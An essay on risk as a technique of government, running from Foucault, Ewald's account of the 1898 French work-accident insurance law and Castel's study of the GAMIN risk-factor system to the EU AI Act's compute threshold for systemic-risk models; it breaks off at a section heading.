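# Risk as a Technique of Government, from Insurance to AI Regulation

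## What governmentality studies mean by government and by risk

Governmentality studies is a body of research, mostly by sociologists, criminologists and political theorists, on how authorities of every kind try to direct the way people behave. It grew out of lectures that the French philosopher and historian Michel Foucault (1926–1984) gave at the Collège de France in 1978 and 1979. Researchers in the field have written about prisons, accountancy, marriage guidance and social insurance. Risk became one of their main subjects because much of modern government consists of estimating what may go wrong, and for how many people, and acting on the estimate.

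In governmentality studies, "government" covers much more than the state. *The Foucault Effect* (1991), edited by Burchell, Gordon and Miller, collected the papers that shaped the field. Gordon's introduction reports Foucault's general definition of government as "the conduct of conduct", meaning any activity that aims to shape, guide or affect how someone acts. Parents, employers, finance ministries and doctors who give dietary advice all govern in this sense. Brute force falls outside the definition, because Foucault spoke of power only where the people subject to it could still act in more than one way. Raising the rent until a tenant leaves is therefore governing, while dragging the tenant out of the building is force.

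Foucault compared government to the running of a ship, an old comparison. Whoever governs a ship is responsible for the sailors, the boat and the cargo, and must allow for winds, rocks and storms, so government deals from the start with uncertain events. He used the word "governmentality" for the forms of reasoning and the practical techniques through which people govern in this way. In the same vocabulary, a technique of rule is any practical device that makes something governable, such as a table of deaths, an insurance premium or a form with boxes to fill in.

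### Law, discipline and security

In his 1977–78 lectures, published as *Security, Territory, Population*, Foucault distinguishes three ways of exercising power, which he calls law, discipline and security. He uses three diseases to explain them.

Medieval authorities dealt with leprosy by law, using regulations and religious rituals to separate lepers from everyone else and shut them out. From the end of the Middle Ages into the seventeenth century, officials dealt with plague by discipline. They divided a stricken town into a grid and told residents when they could go out, what to do at home, what to eat and whom to avoid. Residents had to present themselves to inspectors and open their houses to them.

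Foucault uses eighteenth-century smallpox as his example of security, by which he means the management of probable events rather than policing or defence. Doctors and administrators wanted to know how many people caught the disease, at what age, how many of them died, how often inoculation killed or failed, and how all this affected the whole population. Inoculation, available from about 1720, suited this way of thinking. The doctor deliberately gave the patient a small attack of smallpox under conditions that would prevent a full one.

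By Foucault's figures a newborn child had a two in three chance of catching smallpox, and across the population the death rate from it was 1 in 7.782, or nearly one in eight. Administrators took the overall rate as the normal one and then broke it down by age, region and occupation. Children under three did much worse than the rest, so the task became to pull their rate towards the general curve. Foucault picks out four notions that came in with this work:

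- the case, meaning a sick person as one item in a distribution;
- the risk, meaning the chance that members of a given group will catch the disease or die of it;
- the danger, meaning whatever raises that chance, such as living in a town;
- the crisis, meaning a sudden runaway spread.

According to the editor's notes to the lectures, the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli calculated the effects of inoculation in 1760. He argued that even if the procedure killed some infants, society would gain several thousand people, and that smallpox killed adults who had already become useful. Princes therefore had an interest in favouring inoculation, provided they set aside the individual's point of view. Jean d'Alembert, also a mathematician, attacked the calculation at the Academy of Sciences the same year. A parent deciding for one infant might well have sided with him.

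Foucault also applied the scheme to theft, which shows the role of cost more clearly. A ruler who relies on law forbids theft and hangs the thief. One who relies on discipline watches suspects and tries to reform convicts. Under security, the authorities ask what theft costs, what repressing it costs, and whether to accept a little more theft or a little more repression. They aim to keep theft at a tolerable average, which is rarely zero.

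Law, discipline and security coexist, though which one dominates changes over time. Foucault warned his audience against reading them as three successive historical stages. Security leaves law and discipline in place and often multiplies them. For example, a state that wants to keep crime within a tolerable range needs new statutes and closer surveillance of the people it releases from prison.

### Population and statistics

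Security works on a population, and Foucault thought that eighteenth-century writers had discovered the population in this sense. The mercantilists of the previous century had wanted many subjects for cheap labour and exports, and they expected to manage them by regulation. The physiocrats, a school of French economists, thought a population was much harder to control, because its size depended on climate, trade, taxes, marriage customs, the use of wet nurses and above all the supply of food. People might be unwilling or unable to obey a king's order to multiply, but he could influence them indirectly by adjusting imports, exports and the flow of money.

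Nobody can see a population of this kind without counting it. "Statistics" at first meant the science of the state, and early counts served immediate needs. Foucault says that through the sixteenth century the English drew up tables of deaths only during major epidemics. In the lecture that Burchell and colleagues reprint, he argues that statistics later showed that a population has its own regularities, such as rates of death and disease and cycles of scarcity.

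In his chapter of the same volume, the Canadian philosopher of science Ian Hacking describes an "avalanche of numbers" between 1820 and 1840, when the quantity of published figures grew exponentially. Some of the counting was almost manic. The French lawyer A. M. Guerry, for example, collected 85,564 reports on individual suicides, each with a guess at the motive, and sorted 21,132 people accused of murder or attempted murder into 4,478 classes of motive.

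Other counting met a practical need. British friendly societies, which insured workers against sickness and death, did not know what premiums to charge, and between 1825 and 1827 committees of the House of Commons asked the country's leading statisticians whether sickness followed any law. The chief actuary for the national debt replied that no such law could exist. Within about ten years, investigators had worked out laws of sickness for particular trades and regions, so insurers could now price the risk of falling ill, even though illness itself had not changed.

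Hacking adds that the people who collected the statistics also created the categories. William Farr, who ran the statistics of the Registrar General's office in London, devised the list of causes of death from which the World Health Organization's classification developed. In most countries, a doctor may not lawfully record a cause of death that is not on the official list, and Hacking observes that old age is not on it. Farr saw statistics as a means of intervention because the laws governing a population held only under given conditions, which reformers could change.

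Hacking accepts only part of Foucault's account. He credits the Victorian sanitary reformers, who argued from statistics, with the most important improvement of their age, and he admits he cannot explain why people came to treat everything social as something to count. Industry, trade and epidemics gave them reasons to count many things, but not everything.

### How the field formed

Foucault did this work alongside a seminar, several of whose members became the field's first authors. *Governmentality* (Rose, O'Malley and Valverde, 2006) surveys how the approach spread through the English-speaking world. It spread first to Britain, where in the late 1970s many intellectuals on the left wanted to study law, schooling and medicine without treating them as by-products of the economy, as much Marxist theory did. A short-lived journal, *Ideology & Consciousness*, published papers by two seminar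 members, Pasquale Pasquino and Giovanna Procacci, in 1978, and Foucault's lecture on governmentality in 1979. Rose and colleagues recount that a small group in Britain extended the method to psychology and economic life through the 1980s.

Miller and Rose (2008), two members of that group, write that "We did not start from governmentality". The label came later, for work already under way on psychologists, accountants, social workers and factory managers. Miller and Rose wanted to replace "why" questions about the state with "how" questions about these minor figures: what devices they used, what they took a worker or a schoolchild to be, and how they acted on people's decisions without dictating them. This produced precise, local studies, but it also meant deliberately giving up much causal explanation.

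*The Foucault Effect* (1991) then collected the French and British work in one volume. Its chapters on insurance and risk, by François Ewald, Daniel Defert and Robert Castel, all first appeared there. Nikolas Rose, Pat O'Malley, Mariana Valverde and Mitchell Dean developed the approach further in Britain, Australia and Canada. None of them subscribed to a doctrine, and the volume's editors expressly denied that its contributors formed a school.

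English-speaking readers worked for years from a selection of Foucault's lectures, and the complete 1978 course came out in French only in 2004. Erlenbusch-Anderson (2020), in *The Beginning of a Study of Biopower*, points out that Foucault announced the course as a study of biopower, meaning political strategies directed at human beings as a living species, but most readers took up governmentality and security instead. The smallpox lectures, where Foucault himself treats risk at length, are not in *The Foucault Effect*, so its readers would have learned mainly from Ewald and Castel what the field meant by risk.

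### Two senses of risk

Engineers and safety regulators ordinarily define risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and the European Union's AI Act does the same. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them, so a fault with a 1 in 100 chance of killing ten people and a fault with a 1 in 10 chance of killing one person carry the same risk, 0.1 expected deaths. Many organisations prefer a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other, but the idea is the same. Risk in this sense exists in the world whether or not anyone estimates it, and an analyst may estimate it well or badly.

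Governmentality writers instead treat risk as a way of analysing reality. Ewald, the field's main theorist of insurance, writes in Burchell and colleagues that "Nothing is a risk in itself; there is no risk in reality". He adds that anything can become a risk, depending on how one analyses the danger. Dean similarly describes risk as a set of ways of putting reality into calculable form, so that people can govern it with particular techniques and for particular ends. Chantraine and Cauchie, in *Risque(s) et gouvernementalité*, contrast this passage from Dean with rival sociologies of risk.

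Suppose a child born in a town in 1650 and another born there a century later had the same chance of catching smallpox and of dying from it. They ran the same risk in the engineer's sense, but in the governmentality sense the earlier child faced a danger and not a risk. Physicians of the time thought of smallpox as something that reigned over a place, bound up with its climate and way of life, and no one could have said what the child's chances were. The later child belonged to an age group with a known rate, which an official could compare with other rates, weigh against the hazards of inoculation and try to lower with a campaign.

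Ewald's formula is easy to overstate, and is better read as advice about what to study: who did the counting, how they grouped people, and what they could then do to the people in those groups. Ewald does not deny that people fall ill or have accidents. A table of deaths is useful to an insurer only if people keep dying at roughly the rate in the table, so something outside the calculation limits what anyone can make into a risk.

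Later writers compare both senses with a distinction made by the American economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), Knight argued that "risk" should refer only to chances that can be measured, either by calculation, as with dice, or from the record of many similar cases. A champagne maker cannot tell which bottles will burst but knows roughly what share will, and counts the loss as an ordinary cost. Knight used "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to group with others, such as a firm's launch of a product unlike any before it. He thought business profit was the reward for bearing uncertainty.

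Some later probability theorists, including Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage, undercut Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. They held that a person can assign a probability to any event, and that the bets the person would accept reveal that probability. An uncertainty can also become a risk once enough similar cases have been counted, as the friendly societies found with sickness in about ten years. Whether every uncertainty can become a risk this way depends on whether there are enough similar cases to count.

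### Why the literature has reached AI

Risk has become one of the main concepts used to govern artificial intelligence, so this literature now applies to it. European legislators base a developer's duties on the level of risk they assign to its system. AI researchers publish personal estimates of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, known as P(doom). Insurers are deciding which losses from AI to cover. Each group describes possible future events in a form that other people can act on, often with few past cases to count.

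Four questions about this reading are in dispute. The first is whether probability estimates of AI catastrophe are a technique of rule or only forecasts. The second is whether the AI Act governs through risk in Ewald and Dean's sense or merely uses the term. The third is whether insurers can cover a catastrophic loss at all, when one cause may affect many policyholders at once. The fourth is how much the governmentality reading explains that a plainer account of regulators, companies and their interests would miss.

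## Ewald on insurance and the shift from fault to risk

François Ewald, once Foucault's assistant at the Collège de France, based his account of risk on the French law of 9 April 1898 on accidents at work. He came across this largely forgotten law in the 1970s while studying work accidents for the French Ministry of Labour. His thesis became *L'Etat providence* (1986), and a shorter version was published in English as Ewald (2020), *The Birth of Solidarity*. He argues that French law treated an injury at work as a question of somebody's fault until 1898, when it began to treat it as a risk of industry, on the model of insurance. Ewald thinks this changed what people meant by responsibility and justice, and that the French welfare state grew out of it.

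### Injury as somebody's fault

Article 1382 of the Civil Code of 1804 obliged anyone whose fault had harmed another person to repair the damage, and article 1383 extended this to negligence and imprudence. The code was not written with factories in mind. In the 1830s some appeal courts held that workers accepted the dangers of a job along with the wage, so an injured worker had no claim. But in 1841, as Hordern recounts in *Le droit des accidents du travail au XIXe siècle*, the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, let workers sue their employers under article 1382. The worker still had to prove that the employer was at fault and that this fault had caused the injury.

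Most could not. A parliamentary report of 1887 put the share of accidents without fault at 68%, and another in 1898 put it at 55%. More than three quarters of the 662 accidents that the prefecture at Nantes listed between 1880 and 1894 were recorded as accidental, with nobody responsible. Hordern adds the cases where the worker had made a mistake and those where the family was afraid of going to court, and concludes that probably 90% of victims received nothing. That is an estimate, but even by the lower official figure, more than half of victims had no remedy.

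In *Risk, Insurance, Society*, a 1987 interview with Rabinow and Gandal, Ewald rejects the common belief that employers could always buy justice, because the judgments he had collected consistently went against them. This and the earlier finding can both be true if judges were generous to the minority of workers who got as far as a judgment. Hordern also thinks judges stretched the notion of fault to compensate people. In the Teffaine case of 1896, the Cour de cassation went further and held employers liable for injuries caused by things in their possession, with no need to prove fault.

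Ewald explains why the old rule had seemed fair by reconstructing how French liberals thought about obligation. Writers such as Jean-Baptiste Say and Frédéric Bastiat accepted that the rich ought to help the poor but denied that the poor could have a legal right to that help. Unlike a law against harming others, a legal duty to do good has no clear limit, and Bastiat feared that once legislators began to enforce one, nobody could tell where they would stop. Each person was therefore responsible for foreseeing misfortune and saving against it. A court could shift a loss to someone else only if it found that they had wrongfully caused it, so it had to look for fault.

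Large-scale industry made this hard to sustain. In his chapter for Burchell and colleagues, Ewald quotes a speaker at the first international congress on work accidents, held in Paris in 1889, who observed that a large group of workers in one occupation has about the same number of accidents every year. Although any single accident might look like bad luck or carelessness, the steady yearly totals made accidents look like a regular result of running a mine or a mill.

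### Four things called insurance

Ewald distinguishes four things that people conflate under the word "insurance". One is an abstract technology, the actuary's method of grouping events, estimating how often they happen and dividing the cost. The arithmetic is much the same whether the insurance covers ships, barns or legs. Another is the institution that provides the cover, such as a company, a mutual society or a state fund.

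He places the form of insurance between the two. The form is the shape the technology takes at a given time. The arithmetic doesn't determine whether cover is compulsory, who pays for it, or whether the injured person has a right to the money. Social insurance is thus a different form from commercial insurance, not just a private company under state ownership. Ewald explains the choice of form by what he calls an insurantial imaginary, people's ideas at a given time of what insurance could profitably or usefully do.

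An early failure shows why Ewald's account needs more than the technology and institution of insurance. In 1868 the French state set up a National Accident Insurance Fund. Out of more than three million workers, it covered 2,214 in 1874 and 1,812 in 1880. Ewald explains that few joined because the fund paid only for death and permanent disability, it based its premiums on mining, one of the most dangerous industries, and hardly anyone had heard of it. Workers also hoped for more from the courts, and an employer who enrolled his workers remained just as liable as before. The actuarial method and an institution were both available, but the form the insurance took gave neither workers nor employers a reason to join.

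By the end of the century, politicians and employers of most persuasions saw insurance as the answer to workers' insecurity and argued mainly about who should run it. Ewald would call this a change in the imaginary, the loosest of his four terms. He can show that people had begun to talk about insurance this way, but it is much harder to show that this talk produced the new institutions rather than developing alongside them.

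### Calculable, collective and a capital

Because Ewald holds that anything can become a risk, he can say fairly literally that the insurer "produces risks". Insurers have sold cover against hail, bankruptcy, lawsuits and conscription. An insurer turns hail into a risk by grouping many farms, working out how often hail ruins a crop and offering a fixed sum in return for a premium.

In Burchell and colleagues, such a risk has three characteristics. One is that it is calculable, meaning that its probability can be estimated from a record of similar events. Ewald uses this to contrast the judge with the insurer. A judge starts from an accident and works back to the act without which it would not have happened. An insurer starts from the yearly rate of accidents and doesn't need to know whether any given one was avoidable.

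Risk is also collective. Accident rates describe groups, and Ewald holds that strictly speaking no individual has a risk. The insurer forms the group by selecting and sorting people, and each member counts as a better or worse risk than the others. Even the most careful worker has some chance of hurting someone. Members need not know each other or live in any particular way, whereas a family, a guild or a trade union makes demands on its members' conduct. Ewald thinks this explains much of insurance's political appeal, since people could have the benefits of association and otherwise live as they liked.

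Lastly, the risk is a capital, because the insurer covers a sum of money and not the injury as the victim lives it. A hand can't be replaced and has no market price, so the parties agree in advance on a tariff that sets one sum for a hand and another for a leg. The amounts are arbitrary in relation to the suffering, though they follow a rule. Ewald saw that workers lost something here. A worker who sued was trying to make the employer admit a wrong, and the case could become a fight for personal dignity, whereas a worker who claims on a policy is trying to get as much money as possible from an expert who applies the tariff.

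Calculability, the first of these marks, fits the history badly. Ewald concedes in a note that people practised insurance before anyone had the statistics to rationalise it. Melinda Cooper, who edited Ewald's book in English, writes in her introduction that commercial insurance first spread in fifteenth-century Genoa and long remained close to gambling. Calculability therefore describes mature actuarial insurance, but not everything people have sold as insurance.

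### A pool of 10,000 workers

Suppose that 10,000 workers each have a 1% chance of an accident in a given year, that one worker's accident does not make another's more likely, and that the fund pays 10,000 francs per accident. For simplicity, nobody has more than one accident a year. The expected number of accidents is

10,000 × 0.01 = 100.

The standard deviation, which measures how far the yearly number typically strays from the average, is

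√(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) = √99 ≈ 10.

The fund will therefore face between 80 and 120 accidents in about 95 years out of 100. Its expected bill is 100 × 10,000 francs, or one million francs. Divided among the 10,000 workers, this is 100 francs each. This amount is called the pure premium because it leaves out running costs, profit and any reserve for bad years. If the fund charges 120 francs instead, and has no running costs, it will fall short in only about one year in fifty.

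The steadiness comes from the size of the group. A pool of 100 workers would expect one accident a year, with a standard deviation of about one, so three accidents in a year would be unremarkable but would triple the bill. With 10,000 workers the standard deviation is 10% of the expected number, and with a million it is 1%. A worker who joins the pool trades a small chance of losing 10,000 francs for a certain loss of 100 francs.

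Blame plays no part in the calculation. Suppose that 68 of the 100 accidents were nobody's fault, as in the report of 1887. Under the Civil Code, judges could have awarded damages in at most 32 cases, and in fewer once they had excluded those where the worker was to blame. The fund pays in all 100 cases and the premium is 100 francs regardless, so investigating fault would cost money without changing the payments or the premium. A document of the Belgian lower house, La Chambre, describes a work-accident bill in these terms. The bill's drafters treated all possible accidents as one block, including those with a guilty party and those with an unknown cause, and divided the cost between employers and workers at a flat rate.

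Care still matters, because it affects the rate. If workers or employers became more careless once they knew the fund would pay, and the yearly chance of an accident rose to 1.2%, the premium would have to rise to 120 francs. An insurer can also charge a dangerous factory more than a safe one, but this only requires comparing groups, without deciding who was careless in a particular accident.

### The law of 1898

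Parliament took eighteen years to adopt this way of thinking. In May 1880 Martin Nadaud, a deputy and former worker, proposed a single-article bill that made employers responsible for an injury unless they could prove that the worker was at fault. The bill reversed the burden of proof but still made liability depend on fault. In 1888 the Chamber of Deputies accepted a different principle, "professional risk", which held that accidents were a normal part of mechanised work and that the business should bear their cost as an overhead. The Chamber and the Senate then argued for another ten years, mainly about whether to make insurance compulsory.

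Ewald counts large employers among the main promoters of reform, because they wanted an end to trials and cared mostly about keeping the state from running the insurance. Hordern puts more weight on their delaying tactics in the Senate. Both say that workers' representatives took little part in the technical debate. Daniel Defert, in his chapter for Burchell and colleagues, writes that financiers devised this kind of insurance and that the French workers' movement endorsed it only gradually. The Chamber finally passed the law unanimously and without debate, just before the parliamentary session ended.

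The statute, printed in the *Bulletin de l'Inspection du travail* as *Loi du 9 avril 1898*, covered building, factories, mines, transport and any business that used explosives or a machine not driven by people or animals. Employers in these trades owed compensation for any work accident that kept the victim off work for more than four days. A worker with a total and permanent disability received two thirds of the annual wage for life, and one with a partial permanent disability received half of the resulting loss in wages. Someone who had earned 1,200 francs a year would get 800 francs a year if totally disabled, or 200 francs if still able to earn 800. For a temporary injury, the employer paid half the daily wage from the fifth day. In exchange, workers gave up every other claim against their employer. Most victims would have won nothing by suing under the Civil Code, though a lucky plaintiff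 might have won more than the statute provided.

The statute still gave fault a limited role. Under article 20, a worker who had caused the accident on purpose received nothing. A court could reduce the pension if the worker had committed an "inexcusable fault", and raise it if the employer had. Ordinary carelessness had no effect on compensation, but because worse conduct did, the statute separated fault from risk less sharply than Ewald does.

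The law also did not require employers to insure. Hordern's history of the bills shows that the Senate would not accept such an obligation, although Cooper's introduction to Ewald refers to mandated insurance funds. The law instead guaranteed victims compensation for death or permanent disability. If an employer or insurer failed to pay, the national pension fund would pay, using a surcharge on business taxes, and then try to recover the money. Most large firms bought private cover anyway. By Hordern's figures, insurers collected 98.4 million francs in work-accident premiums in 1907 and spent 85.7 million on claims and medical costs.

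The law also affected criminal justice, which is easy to miss in Ewald's account of the civil courts. Employers made up 2% of the people prosecuted over work accidents in the 1880s and 55% in the 1890s. After 1898 the courts held that an injured worker could no longer bring a criminal case against the employer or join one that the public prosecutor had brought, and such cases almost ceased. Penalties had usually been light, often just a fine, but employers considered a criminal trial a disgrace, and the threat of one had helped workers negotiate. Employers now faced a predictable cost and had much less reason to fear the courts.

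### Responsibility, justice and solidarity

In the interview with Rabinow and Gandal, Ewald describes fault and risk as two ways of managing responsibility. Under the Civil Code, to be responsible was to have acted wrongly. The 1898 law made an employer responsible for a crushed hand in the sense that he had to pay for it, which he could do without admitting any wrongdoing. It separated the question of who caused an injury from the question of who should pay for it, which the code had joined.

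Justice changed in the same way. On the liberal view, losses should stay where they fall unless somebody has wrongfully caused them, and the court's job is to put things back as they were. Insurers divide losses by a rule the group adopted beforehand. Ewald quotes a nineteenth-century writer on life insurance who compares this to players ending a game of chance early and dividing the pot according to each player's chance of winning. In the pool above, each worker pays 100 francs because each has a 1% chance of drawing 10,000. An injured worker can then claim the money as a right, without the gratitude expected of someone who receives charity.

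This rule leaves open how to divide the cost among the insured. An insurer can charge a roofer more than a clerk because roofers fall more often, or the state can charge both the same and have clerks subsidise roofers. Premiums can cover the losses either way. The anarchist writer Pierre-Joseph Proudhon complained that premium rates fell as the insured sum rose, which made insurance one more privilege for the rich. Ewald writes in Burchell and colleagues that extending insurance to as many people as possible "naturally" implies redistribution. That inference seems hasty, since insurers can cover many more people while charging each group its own rate.

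Ewald connects the 1898 law to *solidarisme*, a political doctrine of the French Third Republic which held that people owe one another a debt simply because they live in the same society and benefit from it. Social insurance fixed how much they owed and when. It also involved the state, because a pension may run for forty years and only an institution that expects to outlive its members can promise one with confidence. Ewald adds that the state was also securing its own survival, and calls social insurance "an insurance against revolutions". By the end of the century, in his view, European societies had come to see themselves as vast systems of insurance.

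The pool did not include everyone, however. Under the *Bulletin* text, the family of a foreign worker killed in France received nothing if they were living abroad at the time of the accident. The law did not cover most farm labourers, and legislators extended it to commercial workshops only in 1906 and to forestry in 1914. It also left out occupational disease, because it was hard to establish that a worker had caught it on the job. Cooper criticises Ewald for overlooking how selective early social insurance was, in France and elsewhere. Its designers had in mind a white man in full-time work who supported a family, and other workers often got partial cover or none. Somebody has to make a political decision about who belongs to the pool before an actuary can calculate anything.

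### What the calculation made possible

Ewald argues convincingly that the 1898 law depended on a way of counting accidents. Without a stable accident rate, no one could have argued that injuries were a normal product of mining or told a mine owner roughly what the new duty would cost him. But counting was not enough to bring about the law, since insurance companies were already using probability theory in the eighteenth century and Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte proposed a social insurance scheme in 1850, half a century before the law came into force. When French legislators did act, they had so few figures of their own that they argued from German ones.

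Other pressures also favoured a settlement. Strikes at the Le Creusot steelworks around 1870 discredited the idea that benevolent employers alone could keep the peace. In March 1883, just as the deputies first debated workplace accidents, an explosion at a cartridge factory shocked them. Germany insured its workers against accidents the following year. Hordern also stresses the fear of socialism. The fairest reading is that employers, politicians and workers had their own reasons for wanting a settlement, and that insurance calculations made possible one they could all accept.

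Work accidents were also unusually well suited to insurance. They were frequent and fairly alike, they mostly happened one at a time, and each loss was small compared with the fund. Ewald acknowledges that insurers can cover only losses that are within their means and sufficiently separate and dispersed. But he doubts that these limits are fixed, because reinsurance, in which one insurer passes part of a risk to another, has repeatedly moved them. An insurer in Paris can pass part of a risk to a firm in Munich or Zurich, which balances it against similar risks on the other side of the world.

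Reinsurance provides more capital to cover a large loss, but it cannot supply an accident rate for something that has happened once or never. It also helps less when losses are not independent. If the 1% chance in the example were the chance of a single explosion that injured all 10,000 workers, the pure premium would still be 100 francs, but in the year of the explosion the fund would owe 100 million francs and collect one million in premiums. Ewald wrote in the 1986 edition of his book that Chernobyl and global warming might be beyond what insurance could manage, and he later turned to precaution as a way of governing such dangers.

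## Castel on risk factors, and how AI models are sorted by them

Insurers pay for accidents after they happen, but psychiatrists and social workers try to prevent harm, so they have to decide in advance whom to watch. The French sociologist Robert Castel (1991), in *From dangerousness to risk*, argues that these professions used to examine individuals for signs of danger. By the 1970s, in his account, administrators had begun to sort whole populations by "risk factors", traits that correlate with trouble, and to send a specialist only to those selected. One such factor is a mother's age, which a clerk can record without meeting her. The European Union and AI developers use counterparts of both methods to decide which models need watching.

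### The paradox of dangerousness

Nineteenth-century psychiatrists thought of dangerousness as a quality the patient already had. Castel finds this notion paradoxical, because nobody could prove the quality was there until the patient attacked someone. Before that, a psychiatrist could only guess at a link between present symptoms and a future act. Even calm behaviour did not rule out danger. In an official report on the asylums in 1874, three French doctors wrote of the insane: "Harmless today, they may become dangerous tomorrow."

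Castel explains that psychiatrists usually intervened when in doubt because only one kind of mistake could be discovered. If a patient they left free committed a murder, the mistake was obvious, but nobody could show that a confined patient would have been harmless. For example, if each of 100 patients has a 1% chance of committing a serious assault, confining them all would mean holding about 99 people who would not have assaulted anyone, none of whom could prove it. Leaving them all free would lead to about one assault, for which the psychiatrist would be blamed. The same reasoning holds if the chance is one in a thousand, so fear of blame gave psychiatrists no reason to leave a patient free, however small the risk.

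Cost and practicality limited preventive confinement. Castel calls the French law of 1838 and the Italian law of 1904 on compulsory confinement preventive, because they let the authorities remove people who had shown symptoms but had not yet hurt anyone. But a doctor had to diagnose each person separately, the diagnosis was unreliable, and confining everyone under suspicion would have been very expensive. The number of inmates in France levelled off at around 100,000, which Castel thinks was very few compared with the dangers psychiatrists believed they saw, especially once they had begun to diagnose disorders of will and instinct in people who seemed perfectly lucid.

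### Early reasoning from populations

In the middle of the nineteenth century, the psychiatrist Bénédict Morel saw a way around this. He linked the frequency of mental illness among the poor to their food, housing and drinking, and proposed that the authorities keep a special watch on the groups most affected. He asked a prefect to help him enter families' homes to study how they lived. Castel counts this as reasoning about risk in the modern sense, since Morel argued from correlations. But the only remedy Morel knew was to treat people individually, and in practice he could treat only patients the authorities had already confined.

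Eugenicists used sterilization to stop a supposed threat from passing to the next generation, so they could target far more people than an asylum could hold. In 1914 the president of the American Psychiatric Association listed the "feeble-minded", habitual criminals and confirmed drunkards among those to sterilize, and compared the expected result to wiping out smallpox by vaccination. Eugenicists assumed that these traits were hereditary, which in most cases nobody had shown. The Nazis' crimes then discredited eugenics morally and politically. Castel suspects that it would otherwise have had a long future.

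After the Second World War, the American psychiatrist Gerald Caplan revived the idea of prevention and proposed that psychiatrists advise legislators on matters such as schooling. Castel doubts this could have gone far, because psychiatric training doesn't qualify anyone to reform a school system, and other specialists would have pointed this out.

In Castel's view, all these people still focused on the individual patient or relied on a shaky theory of heredity. Officials broke with this approach when they began to treat a risk as the product of several abstract factors that together make an unwanted event more likely, so they no longer needed to start from a dangerous person.

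### GAMIN

Castel's main example is GAMIN, a computer system that the French health ministry used to pick out infants who might need medical or social help. Castel dates it to 1976. The *2eme rapport d'activité* (1982) of CNIL, the French data-protection authority, puts its start in 1973, and *Le système GAMIN* (Hoffsaes, 1982) describes a gradual introduction from 1974. By 1981 GAMIN covered 34 départements and 60% of the country's young children.

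A doctor examined each child at eight days, nine months and two years, and filled in a certificate. Parents' family allowances depended on attending these examinations. The certificate combined medical findings with social facts such as the parents' occupations and nationality. Clerks entered it into a computer, which checked it against some 170 medical and social risk factors that had little in common. In Castel's examples, a child could be considered at greater risk if the mother was under seventeen or over forty, was unmarried or foreign, or had had a certain illness. When a record matched the criteria, the computer printed a sheet that marked the child as a priority and gave the reasons. A social worker or another specialist might then visit the family to find out whether anything was actually wrong.

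The order of these steps matters to Castel. While a nineteenth-century psychiatrist started with someone whose behaviour had alarmed the people around them, the officials behind GAMIN first listed the outcomes they wanted to prevent, then worked out which traits went with those outcomes, and only then identified families with those traits. A family could therefore come under suspicion before anyone had noticed a problem. Castel thinks this creates almost unlimited occasions to intervene, because nobody can be sure that any situation is free of risk.

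### Specialists, administrators and contact

Castel concludes that surveillance no longer needs contact. An official can sort families' files without seeing the families, and so doesn't have to be near the people being supervised, as a guard or a nurse did.

Castel also thinks that specialists lost authority to administrators. Psychiatrists had once devised new forms of care and persuaded governments to adopt them, as they did with the asylum in the early nineteenth century. Now their diagnoses supplied data for somebody else's decision, and the people they assessed might never become their patients. For example, under a French law of 1975 that affected about two million disabled people, a medical assessment could lead to a place in a sheltered workshop where nobody provided treatment. Castel writes that the administrator who controlled the data "holds all the cards".

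GAMIN's history gives this last claim little support. Hoffsaes found that the ministry could not impose the system, because the départements had to approve its running costs, and the councils of Morbihan and Haute-Garonne refused to pay in 1979 and 1980. Most doctors left out details that might hurt a child if they leaked. Nearly all the social workers in Paris and Val-de-Marne decided not to answer the priority sheets. Even a service that cooperated might decide a visit was unnecessary or have nobody to send. Castel's account does fit one episode, in which critics attacked the criteria and the ministry let each département choose its own, but the départements chose almost the same ones.

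CNIL gave an adverse opinion on GAMIN in June 1981. It objected to the automated preselection of children and noted that many of the criteria depended on a doctor's opinion. The results could also take so long that doctors had to decide without them. CNIL let the ministry keep using the data for anonymous statistics.

Castel also overstates the end of direct contact. Doctors saw each child before the sorting, and a social worker might see the family after it, so only the sorting took place at a distance. *Pre-Crime and the ‘Control Society’* (2023) argues more carefully that authorities still target individuals but know them mainly through their risk group. The older focus on dangerous individuals also survived. According to *Governing risky individuals* (Rose, 1998), risk assessment became central to psychiatry while public alarm about a few "monstrous individuals" led to new demands for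 preventive detention.

### Sorting AI models by computation

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". The definition, which the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes, covers large-scale effects of a model's high-impact capabilities on matters such as public health, security and fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the legal test is whether a model has such capabilities, and the law presumes that it does if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the elementary calculations a computer performs.

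Nobody has to examine the model to apply this presumption. For the usual kind of language model, a common rule of thumb is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where the parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and the tokens are the pieces of text in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the line. With 20 trillion tokens the same model needs 1.2 × 10²⁵ and falls above it. A developer can work this out before training begins. According to AlgeriaTech's *Why 2 August 2026 Is the Real Enforcement Date*, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or reasonably foreseeing that it will. Officials can thus classify a model that doesn't exist yet, whereas GAMIN at least waited for the child to be born.

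The amount of computation is a risk factor in Castel's sense because the European Commission uses it as a stand-in for something harder to observe. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the threshold as an initial way to capture the most advanced models.

But the comparison fails in two ways. GAMIN combined many unlike factors, while the presumption uses only one. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and it combines several factors to do so. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* lists factors including the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data and the amount of computation. The European Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can also be decisive.

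The more serious difference is in what the factor predicts. The designers of GAMIN chose factors they thought were associated with disability and illness, which doctors could observe and count. Computation is associated with a model's capability, and no one has a record of thousands of models, some of which caused disasters, that would show how much more dangerous a model becomes when its developer doubles the computation. Inferring harm from capability is therefore a matter of judgement, and the threshold is a risk factor without the statistics that Castel had in mind.

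As Castel would have expected, administrators control the risk factor. The Commission can change the threshold on its own authority, and Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted it raised to lighten the burden on their companies. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 observers expected tens of models to exceed the threshold within months, and the Commission had still not promised to update it. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page describes the threshold as under review.

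### Testing the model itself

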